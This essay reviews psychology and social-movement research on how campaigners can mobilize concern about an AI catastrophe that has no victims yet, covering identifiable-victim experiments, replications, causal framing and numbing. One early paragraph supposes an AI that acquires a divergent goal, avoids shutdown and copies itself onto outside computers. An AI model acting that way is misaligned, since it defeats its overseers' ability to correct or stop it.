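# Mobilizing public concern about an AI catastrophe that has no victims yet

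## What it means for a catastrophe to have no victims yet

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. None has happened, but researchers, advocacy groups and some of the people who run AI companies warn that one could, and many of them want laws to prevent it. In a democracy, passing such laws usually requires public support. AI campaigners have the unusual difficulty of seeking it without a victim to introduce to reporters, whereas opponents of cigarettes could introduce a man with lung cancer. The people AI campaigners hope to save are still alive, and may come to no harm even if the campaign fails.

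An AI catastrophe might start with a company building a system to run its software, its purchasing and much of its research. The company trains the system by rewarding good results, but the system ends up with a goal slightly different from the one the company intended. Nobody notices, because for years the two goals lead to the same behavior. The system cannot reach its goal if it is switched off, so it acts to avoid shutdown and copies itself onto computers the company does not control. By the time engineers see the problem, banks, power grids and laboratories depend on the system, and every attempt to remove it fails.

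People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want stronger regulation of AI, but they acknowledge in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that both experts and the public rate catastrophic outcomes as unlikely in surveys. Campaigners therefore have to argue that the danger exists before they can discuss what to do about it.

### Identified, statistical and future victims

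Much of the vocabulary for victims goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would flood the post office with coins to save her. He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would get worse and preventable deaths would rise almost imperceptibly. He expected few people to cry over that report or write a check.

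The girl is an identified victim, meaning a particular person who is already hurt or already in danger. The public need not know her name. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, put the dividing line at whether the victim is already determined. A family that a charity has picked from its waiting list counts as identified even if donors never learn which family it is, while a family that the charity will pick next week does not. (In their experiments, that difference alone raised donations.)

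The extra hospital patients are statistical victims, meaning that a predicted number of people will be harmed but nobody can say which people. In an example from Banzhaf (2013), *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, cleaner air in a city of one million lowers each resident's risk of early death by only 1 in 500,000, or 0.0002 percentage points. This saves two lives on average, but even afterwards nobody could identify the people who were saved.

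Schelling did not think the stronger reaction to the girl was a mistake, according to a commentary reproduced on Econlib, an economics website. A community may spend millions to rescue one trapped miner and then refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save a life a year on average. In Schelling's view, the community is buying different things, because accepting a small risk of a car crash is a different act from leaving a known person to die. If that is right, better statistics alone will not make the public treat the two cases alike.

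A future victim is someone who would be harmed by an event that has not happened yet. Some future victims are also statistical victims, such as the people who will die on the roads next year. Officials can forecast the number of road deaths from previous years' totals, but they can't know who will die until the deaths occur. An AI catastrophe has no past totals on which to base a forecast. If the catastrophe were extinction, everyone would die, but nobody knows whether it will happen.

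People do sometimes fight for future victims, and the history behind Schelling's essay contains a case. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. As Banzhaf recounts, RAND's analysts looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage for a fixed budget, and they gave the lives of the aircrews a weight of zero. Their computers duly recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The generals were furious. The strike never took place, so every one of those airmen was a future victim of an event that stayed hypothetical, but many of the generals had been pilots themselves and could easily picture the cockpit. (They also wanted jets, and the study favored propellers, so sympathy was not their only motive.)

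Schelling later turned a similar thought into a principle. He asked what it was worth to lower the chance of death, then asked, "Worth to whom?" His answer was that it was worth something to the people who might die, so they should have a say. On that principle, anyone exposed to a risk can speak about it now, even if it hasn't harmed them.

### Concern, salience and mobilization

Concern, salience and mobilization are separate measures of how the public responds to a risk. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about it. Salience is how highly they rank the issue against others, especially when the pollster offers no list. Mobilization is what they do because of their concern, such as contacting a legislator, joining a group or marching.

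In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people below an old dam, a pollster asks residents whether they worry that the dam might fail, and 7,000 say yes. The pollster then asks them to name the most important problem facing the town. Many name rents or the closed clinic, and 100 name the dam. When the council debates repairs, six residents attend. The residents answered honestly and didn't change their minds. Saying yes to the first question took no effort, but answering the second meant choosing between the dam and problems like rent, and attending the meeting took an evening.

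Opinion on AI was roughly similar in 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues reported that about 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about loss of control, but AI ranked low among the problems people thought important. They regard the gap as serious because political insiders and institutions largely decide issues that few voters rank highly. A legislator who has seen all three numbers about the dam knows that nobody will lose a seat over it, even if someone who read only the first poll might expect a crowd on Tuesday.

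High salience does not guarantee that people will turn out, either. In *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson lists reasons why people who fully agree with a cause stay home. They may doubt that anything they do would change the result, or they may lack friends in the movement, who often draw people in. Taking part may be risky, a child may be sick that night, or the political moment may be wrong. A campaign that only repeats the warning removes none of these obstacles, because none of them depends on whether people believe the warning.

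### What victims do for a campaign

Now suppose the dam breaks and floods one street. First, the victims provide proof that the danger was real. Before the flood, one engineer called the dam unsafe, another called it sound, and the town had to choose between their forecasts. The flood settles that question, though the engineers may still disagree about the cause.

The people on the street can also testify. In *Constructing Social Protest* (1995), Gamson observes that people distinguish what someone has lived through from what someone knows secondhand, and generally trust their own experience more. A neighbor's account of the water on her stairs is much closer to firsthand experience than an engineer's diagram. Experts who warn of an AI catastrophe are always in the engineer's position because, even if they are eminent and right, none of them can describe having lived through one.

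Victims can also go to court. To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing. The Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that this requires a concrete injury, either actual or imminent, which the plaintiff can trace to the defendant and which a ruling would probably remedy. A family with a ruined house easily meets the first condition. A person who fears that AI will escape human control in ten years would probably fail it, because the Court excludes conjectural or hypothetical injuries. A person without standing loses the chance to win damages and to obtain the defendant's internal documents, which plaintiffs can usually demand once a case gets past its early stages. Campaigners can learn a great deal from these documents.

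Lastly, victims join campaigns because their own lives are at stake, which gives them a reason to give up their time that sympathetic strangers lack. The evidence for this is mixed. Gamson reviews work by the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, who found in earlier studies that crime victims did not regard crime as a more serious national problem than other people did. Americans with close relatives serving in Vietnam did not rank the war higher either. Iyengar and Kinder then ran experiments of their own, in which they showed people edited television news with no coverage, some coverage or extensive coverage of civil rights, Social Security and unemployment, and afterwards asked which problems facing the country mattered most.

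Black viewers were especially responsive to the amount of coverage of civil rights, and elderly viewers to the amount of coverage of Social Security. But unemployed viewers responded to the amount of coverage of unemployment no differently from people with jobs. Iyengar and Kinder explained this by saying that Black and elderly Americans saw the problem as happening to a group they belonged to, while the unemployed saw a private misfortune. So being harmed is not enough to make people campaign. Someone also has to persuade them that they belong to a group that shares the harm, and for an AI catastrophe the natural group is the whole human race, which is hard to feel like a member of.

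### Harm and the people responsible for it

Gamson thinks the outlook that supports protest has three components: moral indignation about a harm (injustice), the belief that people acting together can change things (agency), and a sense of "we," which he thinks needs a "they" with different interests or values (identity). Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing research on how movements present their causes, likewise describe a successful message as one with a clear group who suffer the injustice and an obvious group responsible for it.

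The injustice component depends heavily on who or what people blame. Rain on a parade may seem unfair, but it makes no sense to be angry at the clouds. Gamson argues that indignation requires human actors who have motives and are partly responsible for the suffering. These actors can be corporations or government agencies. They may be greedy or indifferent rather than malicious, and they may be under pressure from larger forces. Blaming an abstraction such as "the system" or "human nature" undermines indignation. Gamson also warns that a campaign that finds someone to blame may choose the wrong target or leave the conditions that caused the harm unchanged.

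AI campaigners have half of what this account requires. They can name the executives whose companies deliberately build the systems, but they cannot yet point to any suffering. Its absence also weakens the blame, and Small and Loewenstein suggest why. Responsibility is much less clear before a disaster than after one, because nobody can take responsibility for every tragedy that might occur. Campaigners can reply that a company wrongs people by risking their lives without their consent, even if no disaster follows. That is a respectable moral argument, but whether it makes people as angry as a death does is an empirical question that Gamson's theory cannot answer. The theory had also been tested less than its influence might suggest. Benford (1997) complained that research on how movements frame issues had neglected systematic empirical studies.

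In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people start attributing it to human action instead of fate. Advocates tell competing stories about the cause, which Stone sorted into four types according to whether anyone directed the action and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Somebody intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
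|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: a firm knowingly sells a product that harms people | Inadvertent cause: a well-meant policy has harmful side effects |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: a machine, or a person following orders, carries out somebody else's will | Accidental cause: a storm or an earthquake |

The type of causal story matters because it determines who has to pay for the harm or stop causing it. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, uses cigarette manufacturers as an example of the intentional type and floods as an example of the accidental type, in which no person or group is at fault. A story can also unite strangers by showing them that the same party has harmed them all.

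The AI disaster described earlier could fit more than one type. The company would call it an accident that nobody could have foreseen, or at worst an inadvertent side effect of useful work. Campaigners would answer that the executives had heard the warnings and carried on. That would bring the disaster closer to the intentional type, although knowingly taking a risk is not the same as wanting the result. Disputes over causes ordinarily start from an agreed harm, but here the company can dispute the cause and also deny that any harm will occur.

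In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns that cross national borders, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that activists do best on issues of legal equality of opportunity and issues of bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, especially when the harm can be traced through a short, clear chain of causes to somebody responsible. International women's networks, for example, had worked for years on discrimination and equality, and grew quickly once they took up violence against women. Activists persuaded people that the World Bank was responsible for the damage from projects it paid for directly. They had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger and food riots, because many more steps lay between its lending and the harm.

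An AI catastrophe only partly meets this standard. The bodily harm would be extreme, but it would not fall on any particular vulnerable person. The causal chain from a company's training run to a death is long, and most of its links are predictions. Keck and Sikkink drew their pattern from case studies, so it describes what has tended to work and does not prove that anything else must fail. It still gives campaigners a reason to look for a nearer harm with a shorter causal chain, even if they fear another harm more.

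### Four questions for every campaign

Anyone who wants to compare campaigns that had victims with campaigns that had none can put the same four questions to each.

- **Who suffered harm?** The answer should say whether the victims were identified, statistical or future ones, and whether the public could see them.
- **Who spoke?** Patients and bereaved parents bring experience, while scientists bring forecasts. Some campaigns have had both.
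- **Whom did the campaigners blame?** A named company, a government and "technology" are very different targets, and the length of the causal chain belongs in the answer.
- **What did they win?** Higher concern in a poll, a higher place among voters' priorities, a march and a law are separate results. A law can also have causes other than the campaign that asked for it, so the order of events matters here as much as the outcome.

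## Experiments on named and statistical victims

Schelling's prediction about the girl and the hospitals was an educated guess that psychologists did not test carefully until decades later. They call the pattern he described the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to statistical victims. The usual illustration is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. That money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

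AI campaigners have no named victim like Jessica, the child in the well. How much this hurts them depends on how much more strongly people respond to named victims than to statistical ones, and on why they do. A child in a well differs from a statistic in several ways, any of which could contribute to the effect, and an AI catastrophe may share some of those features and lack others.

### Four possible causes

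Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, identified four such differences and designed experiments to separate them. Jessica's case was vivid, since television viewers saw her picture and her tearful parents. Her death was also certain unless somebody acted, whereas a statistical death is only probable, and people tend to dislike a sure loss more than a gamble with the same average loss. (Most would rather take a 50 percent chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain.) The public judged her case after the accident, when people naturally ask who is responsible. Finally, she was the only child in the well, so rescuers could save the whole group at risk.

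Jenni and Loewenstein illustrate the last point with plane crashes. If 120 people are likely to die in crashes this year, they are 120 among millions of passengers, but once a plane has crashed and killed all 120 people on board, the victims are 120 out of 120.

In the first experiment, 127 participants, most of them students, read pairs of short scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differed mainly in one of the four features, and action could save the same number of lives in both, at least on average. Eighty-six participants read the scenarios in random order and rated from 1 to 5 how much attention each deserved compared with other risks that the government handles.

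| Possible cause | Scenario A | Scenario B | Rated A higher | Rated B higher | Rated them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary, briefly described, needs rescue after a crash | An undescribed person needs the same rescue | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Bad yogurt will kill exactly 10 people | Bad yogurt will kill about 10 people, perhaps more or fewer | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion | A program saves 25 of 25 people killed each year at one interchange | A program saves 25 of 50,000 people killed each year on US roads | 44 | 13 | 29 |
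| Judgment after the event | A pesticide has already poisoned someone | A pesticide is about to poison someone | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Most people rated most pairs equal. The proportion pair was the only one in which the largest group took a side, and it preferred to save 25 out of 25. The other 41 participants saw the two scenarios in each pair side by side, so they could tell that both would save the same number of lives. They still favored the higher proportion, by 21 to 3, but they no longer clearly favored saving the certain victims (11 to 8). Jenni and Loewenstein took this to mean that people stand by the proportion effect when they think about it, but favor certain victims without intending to.

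Contrary to the prediction, people who had a preference about timing leaned toward acting before the harm. The scenario may explain this, because officials could have prevented the poisoning at no cost by leaving the field unsprayed.

In a second experiment, Jenni and Loewenstein gave more realistic scenarios to 121 visitors at Pittsburgh airport. They first checked that the effect existed. Some participants imagined running a hospital and refusing an expensive treatment with a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child who was dying of lead poisoning. Others imagined refusing to pay for community-wide lead tests with the same chance of saving a life. When a child then died in the scenario, the first group felt more responsible.

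But when the scenarios varied only one feature at a time, most of the differences disappeared. Participants read about a man trapped in a collapsed parking garage and said whether they would close a nearby highway to make him slightly safer. Describing him and quoting his wife did not increase support for the closure, and neither did a photograph. The proportion of victims who would be saved again made the most difference. A project to protect pedestrians got the highest priority when it would save two of the four people who died at an intersection, and the lowest when the same two were among 1,700 road deaths across Pennsylvania.

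Even that result fell just short of statistical significance. If proportion made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly 6 times in 100, and the usual limit is 5. Jenni and Loewenstein still wondered whether to rename the whole phenomenon the "percentage of reference group saved effect."

### Applying the causes to extinction

Human extinction caused by AI lacks the first three features because it has no identifiable victims, it is far from certain, and people have to judge it before it happens. In these experiments, though, the absence of those features made little difference. Vivid description had no significant effect, and participants as a group did not favor rescue over prevention.

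Certainty mattered in one test but not in others. In one of the others, which is fairly close to the AI case, Jenni and Loewenstein asked 100 people about a law against plastic packaging that suffocated an average of 20 small children a year. Some read that the yearly number ranged from 15 to 25, and others that it ranged from 0 to 40. The possibility that no child would die did not significantly reduce support for the law.

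Extinction gets the highest possible score on the fourth feature, because the group at risk is all of humanity, and everyone in it would die. So the best-supported of the four causes predicts strong concern about AI extinction, even without a victim.

There are two good reasons not to put much weight on that prediction. One is that extinction is hard to place on the continuum Jenni and Loewenstein describe, which runs from small risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2 percent. If it happens, everyone dies, which puts it at the high end. But beforehand, each person faces a 2 percent risk of death, the same as from a disease that is sure to kill one person in fifty, which puts it much nearer the low end. The proportion effect therefore predicts strong concern only in people who picture the event rather than the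 odds.

The other reason is that the experiments raised the proportion by keeping the number of lives saved the same and shrinking the group, from everyone killed on the roads of a whole country or state to the people killed at a single junction. Jenni and Loewenstein concede that saving 25 out of 25 may have looked more effective or better value for money. A law on AI has no such advantage, because it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by an amount that nobody can measure, and nobody could identify afterwards the people it had saved.

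### Experiments with donations

Jenni and Loewenstein asked participants for their opinions, with no money at stake. Small and Loewenstein used real money, and they doubted that proportion fully explained the identifiable victim effect. They held the size of the group constant and revealed nothing about the victim except that one had already been chosen.

In the laboratory version, each of 76 students received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the tokens by drawing an unlucky card. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with one who had lost theirs, identified only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who knew they would draw it afterwards gave $2.12.

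In the field version, 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh decided how much of $5 to give to the housing charity with the waiting list. They gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it had not. In the first case 69.5 percent of people gave something, compared with 56.9 percent in the second.

The two experiments don't show that AI campaigners have the same handicap as the charity that has yet to choose whom to help. In both, somebody was certainly in need, and the only uncertainty was who. Neither experiment tested uncertainty about whether there will be any victims at all, which is what campaigners face with extinction.

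Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, tested whether identifying victims still makes people willing to give more when there are several victims. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. Some students received no further details, while others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names along with pictures. For a single child, the average amount students said they would give rose from 47 shekels with no details to 84 with all the details. For the group of eight, it was 44 shekels with no details and 43 with all the details.

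A second study, with 112 students, found the same pattern, and students reported the most distress over a single identified child. In the third study, 78 students could give away real money, including the 10 shekels they had just earned. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight identified children. If these results are right, putting names and faces to a crowd of possible AI victims would achieve little. Kogut and Ritov warn that the victims in their studies were attractive young children from the students' own society, and that other victims might not produce the effect.

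*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments. In one, 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then read a request for donations from Save the Children. One version showed a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that any donation would go to her. The other gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Jessica's rescue as an example.

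| | Request about Rokia | Request with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| **No lesson** | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| **Lesson about the effect** | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less. Their gifts to the statistical victims did not rise significantly, so total donations fell. In another experiment, with 159 people, Small and colleagues found that adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. They also found that people gave less to Rokia after doing arithmetic problems than after describing their feelings, but the choice of task did not affect gifts to statistical victims.

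Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for a single victim without creating any for large numbers of victims. That would be a problem for AI campaigners, who need people to think carefully about probabilities. However, thinking does not always make people less generous. Small and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which participants decided which AIDS patients should have subsidized drugs. Liberals were harsher on patients they blamed for their own infection when a second task distracted them, but treated these patients the same as blameless ones when they could give the question their full attention.

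Rokia also differs from the statistics in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which difference raised donations. She is a single child, she has a picture and a story, the charity has already chosen her, and a few dollars would cover a larger share of her needs than of the needs of millions.

### Does the effect hold up?

Each of these experiments was small, and small samples can produce large differences by chance. A meta-analysis gives a better estimate by pooling many studies. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of .05 between having an identified victim and helping. The correlation was statistically significant but tiny, corresponding to a campaign in which 47.5 percent of people help statistical victims and 52.5 percent help an identified one.

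*The identifiable victim effect* also reports that the effect seemed reliable mainly when there was a single victim, or when the appeal asked for money, showed a photograph of a child in poverty, or concerned victims who bore little responsibility for their need. Rokia's case fits these conditions almost perfectly.

Even the average of .05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data to correct for this publication bias. Their corrected estimate of the correlation was .002, and they calculated that the data were about 15 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. Feldman, in a signed peer review, points out that the three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect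 even before correction. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

The correction used a Bayesian method that fits many statistical models to the data and averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that fit better. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a Replication Index blog post about the method in general, argues that the method's default settings can shrink a real effect toward zero twice. First, the models that allow for an effect initially assume that small effects are more likely than large ones. Then the method averages their estimate with models in which the effect is exactly zero, which initially get half of the probability. In the post's example, a true effect of .20 shrinks to .10 in the first step and to .05 in the second.

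This objection matters less here. Without the correction, the average goes back to Lee and Feeley's .05, which is still tiny, and the study with 12,802 participants needed no correction. A second objection in the same post is stronger. When effects differ a lot between studies, an average of zero does not show that every effect is zero. Identifying a victim could still help a charity that shows one poor child and asks for cash, but do nothing or even backfire elsewhere.

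However, Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment, and identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations (at most 0.3 percent, at the upper end of their margin of error). FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as failed.

In 2019, another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans, 1,835 of whom remained after exclusions. The original study had used 112 students. The team reused the original pictures, slightly distorted, and gave the children common American names. People offered about the same amount whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and faces. They offered less only when the team described the children as Russian.

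A weakness of the 2019 replication was that it used imaginary money. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. They had no real money to lose, and the average answer was about $3, with many people offering the full $5. The study could not detect any extra sympathy in people who had already offered the maximum. Kogut and Ritov had let students name any sum, but their second study also used imaginary money, so imaginary money alone cannot explain why the effect vanished.

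### What campaigners can infer

On average, identifying a victim seems to add little or nothing to what people give. The evidence therefore does not support the idea that a cause without a named victim is bound to fail. It also gives campaigners little reason to expect a single sad story about AI to transform public opinion, at least through sympathy alone.

The experiments cannot show how much having no victims weakens a campaign, because almost every comparison had real or imagined victims on both sides. The millions in the Save the Children statistics were already going hungry, and the unidentified child in Jerusalem was as sick as the identified one. The researchers varied how they presented the victims. Victims can also serve a campaign as proof, witnesses, plaintiffs and committed members, and none of these roles depends on the identifiable-victim effect.

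The proportion effect is more promising for AI campaigners because they can say that everyone is at risk, which a charity usually cannot. They should treat it as an idea to test on their own messages, since a risk at a Pittsburgh intersection is very different from a risk to the whole human race.

Giving to charity is also an imperfect guide to political action. The donors in these experiments had just received a few dollars from a stranger and could help by leaving some of it in an envelope, whereas political action can take up an evening or lead to an argument with a neighbor. A small gift also buys some food or building materials even if nobody else gives, but a letter to a legislator may achieve nothing unless thousands of other people write too. Someone who feels sorry for a victim may give money but not join a march, for the reasons Gamson listed.

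Jenni and Loewenstein asked which risks deserved the government's attention and which laws or projects deserved priority, so the proportion effect is more relevant to AI policy than the donation results are. But a high rating on a questionnaire measures concern, not mobilization.

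## Why concern does not grow with the number of deaths

Campaigners who cannot name a victim can still cite a death toll, which for human extinction would be about 8 billion. But psychologists have good evidence that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, and weaker evidence that it can even shrink as the number rises. If concern did grow in proportion, preventing human extinction would attract more of it than any other cause.

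### From Hiroshima to the laboratory

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton wrote about "psychic numbing" in *Death in Life* (1967), his study of survivors of the Hiroshima bombing. Survivors told him they quickly stopped feeling anything. The numbness was useful because rescuers who felt the full horror of every death could not have kept working.

Thirty years later, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, described a numbing that affects people who are in no danger and only read about deaths. They compared this numbing, which is a limit of perception and protects nobody, to eyesight. One extra candle is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a room where a hundred are already burning. If people perceive deaths in the same way, the 88th death will trouble them less than the first.

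In their second experiment, 162 students considered whether a small country should send a water-purifying plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 on average for camps of 11,000 people, but at 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time to the small camps and 59 percent of the time to the large ones. (These averages leave out students who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.)

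In a third experiment, 165 students imagined running a foundation and said how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds of them required more lives saved when the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students ranked three treatments and could see how many lives each would save, more than 60 percent ranked them by that number. So people are less numb when they can compare the options directly.

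These results overlap with the proportion effect, since 1,500 people are a larger share of a small camp than of a large one. The same is true of a famous study by William Desvousges and colleagues, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), which asked three groups of people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Researchers call this scope insensitivity, meaning that the size of a problem barely affects what people will do about it. However, the groups also learned that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 percent of the population, so anyone who judged by proportion would have seen all three losses as small.

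### Two curves

A simple formula for numbing is v(n) = n^a, where v(n) is how much concern someone feels about n deaths and a is between 0 and 1. Because a is below 1, each death adds less concern than the one before. If a were 1, every death would add the same amount.

With a = 0.5, the weight is the square root of the number of deaths, so 100 deaths weigh ten times as much as one, and eight billion weigh about 89,000 times as much as one. If the chance of extinction is 5 percent, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. But the weight of that threat is 5 percent of 89,000, or about 4,500, which is the weight of 20 million certain deaths. Someone who felt this way would treat the threat as if it were one-twentieth as large as the expected number of deaths implies.

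The exponent of 0.5 is only illustrative, and nobody has measured one for extinction. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a study in which people judged how large various wars were. Their judgments gave an exponent of 0.32, at which 8 billion deaths would weigh about 1,500 times as much as one. But when the researchers expressed the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, and the numbing almost disappeared.

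The psychologist Christopher Olivola argues in an article for the British Academy that concern grows more slowly as death tolls rise because people compare a new toll with the ones they remember. Most deadly events kill few people, so people remember many small tolls and very few large ones. If he is right, a catastrophe that killed 1 billion people might seem about as bad as one that killed 8 billion, because both are far beyond anything people remember.

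Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, argued that a flattening curve, on which each further death adds less concern, could not explain why the public ignores genocide. On such a curve, the first deaths cause strong concern and later deaths never reduce it. Yet in all of 2004, during the genocide in the Darfur region of Sudan, ABC's nightly news covered the killings for only 18 minutes, NBC's for five and CBS's for three. Slovic therefore proposed a second curve, on which feeling is strongest for one person, starts to weaken at two and collapses at some larger number. He called this loss of feeling numbing, a term he took from Lifton, who had used it for a reaction that helped rescuers act rather than one that stops bystanders from acting.

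On the first curve, a larger number of deaths always raises concern a little, but on the second, a campaign's warning of 8 billion deaths could move people less than the death of one child.

### Does compassion fade?

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues provide the main evidence for the second curve in *Compassion Fade* (2014). They asked Swedish students to give to Rokia, the girl in the Save the Children experiments, to a boy called Moussa, or to both together. With imaginary money, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. With real money, they gave 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for the pair. This smaller difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that two children could not attract larger donations than one.

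In another experiment, 107 students gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Sensors on their faces picked up less activity in the muscle used for smiling when they looked at more than one child. Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that people give less to groups because they feel less of the warmth that comes with helping. Other psychologists, Cameron and Payne, think people turn their attention away from a large group's suffering because they expect it to overwhelm them.

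The drop in donations disappeared when the children were shown as a family. Students offered 20 kronor for eight unrelated children but 32.1 kronor for a family of eight in a single photograph, about the same as for one child. AI campaigners would have more trouble presenting humanity as one family, because 8 billion strangers are much harder to picture that way than eight children in a photograph.

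*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019) pooled 95 samples with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help. Publication bias may inflate that result, and the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's study did not find this effect. *Compassion for all*, a study of online crowdfunding, found that projects raised more money when the group of victims seemed larger.

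The evidence that concern levels off as deaths rise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it collapses. Västfjäll and colleagues did find a decline, but real donations fell by only 14 percent when the number of children rose from one to eight. No experiment has tracked the decline up to thousands of victims, let alone billions, and Slovic himself wrote that his account needed further testing.

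### Deaths in the future

An AI catastrophe would happen in the future, if at all, and people may care less about a death because it is far away in time.

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney (1994) asked people in about 3,000 households to choose between programs that would save lives now and programs that would save more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply that the value placed on saving a life falls by about 7 percent a year over 25 years and 4 percent a year over 100 years.

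In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Shane Frederick (2003) showed that such figures depend heavily on how researchers word the question. Some wordings produced steep discounting, while others suggested that people valued present and future lives about equally. Someone who prefers to save lives today may doubt that the later program will work, or expect medicine to solve the problem first, rather than think future people matter less.

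An experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues shows how people react to a named victim of an accident that has not happened. They asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for dealing with a leaking chemical train. Plan A had an even chance of killing 60 people or 40. Plan B had an even chance of killing 150 people or none, and about half of the students chose it. In another version, plan B's better outcome was one death instead of none, that of a chemical engineer named John Davis, whose picture the students saw. Only 34 percent chose plan B in that version.

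Adding Davis gave the students a victim with a name and face, but it also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many of them had found attractive. The experiment had no version with one unnamed death, so it can't show how much his name and face mattered, or whether campaigners should name people who would die in an AI catastrophe.

### What people think of extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised to find out why people think extinction would be bad. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these outcomes in that order, but it is less obvious which gap is larger. Someone who cares mostly about the people killed should say the first, because it contains 6.4 billion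 deaths and the second only 1.6 billion. The second gap should seem larger to someone who cares mostly about humanity's future, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

Schubert and colleagues say people find extinction "uniquely bad" if they see a larger gap between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second. They put the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and gave some of them different versions. The percentages cover only those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

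| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore focus on the immediate deaths unless prompted to think further ahead. Someone who counts every life equally would also find 6.4 billion deaths worse than 1.6 billion, so numbing isn't needed to explain this. The result does suggest that "everyone will die" and "humanity will have no future" are different messages, and that few people think of the second unprompted. Among people who already considered reducing such risks the most important cause, 86 percent found extinction uniquely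 bad without prompting.

Most people do want to prevent extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78 percent thought extinction would be bad. On average, respondents rated work to prevent it as a higher funding priority than areas such as education and health care, though the whole survey was about extinction.

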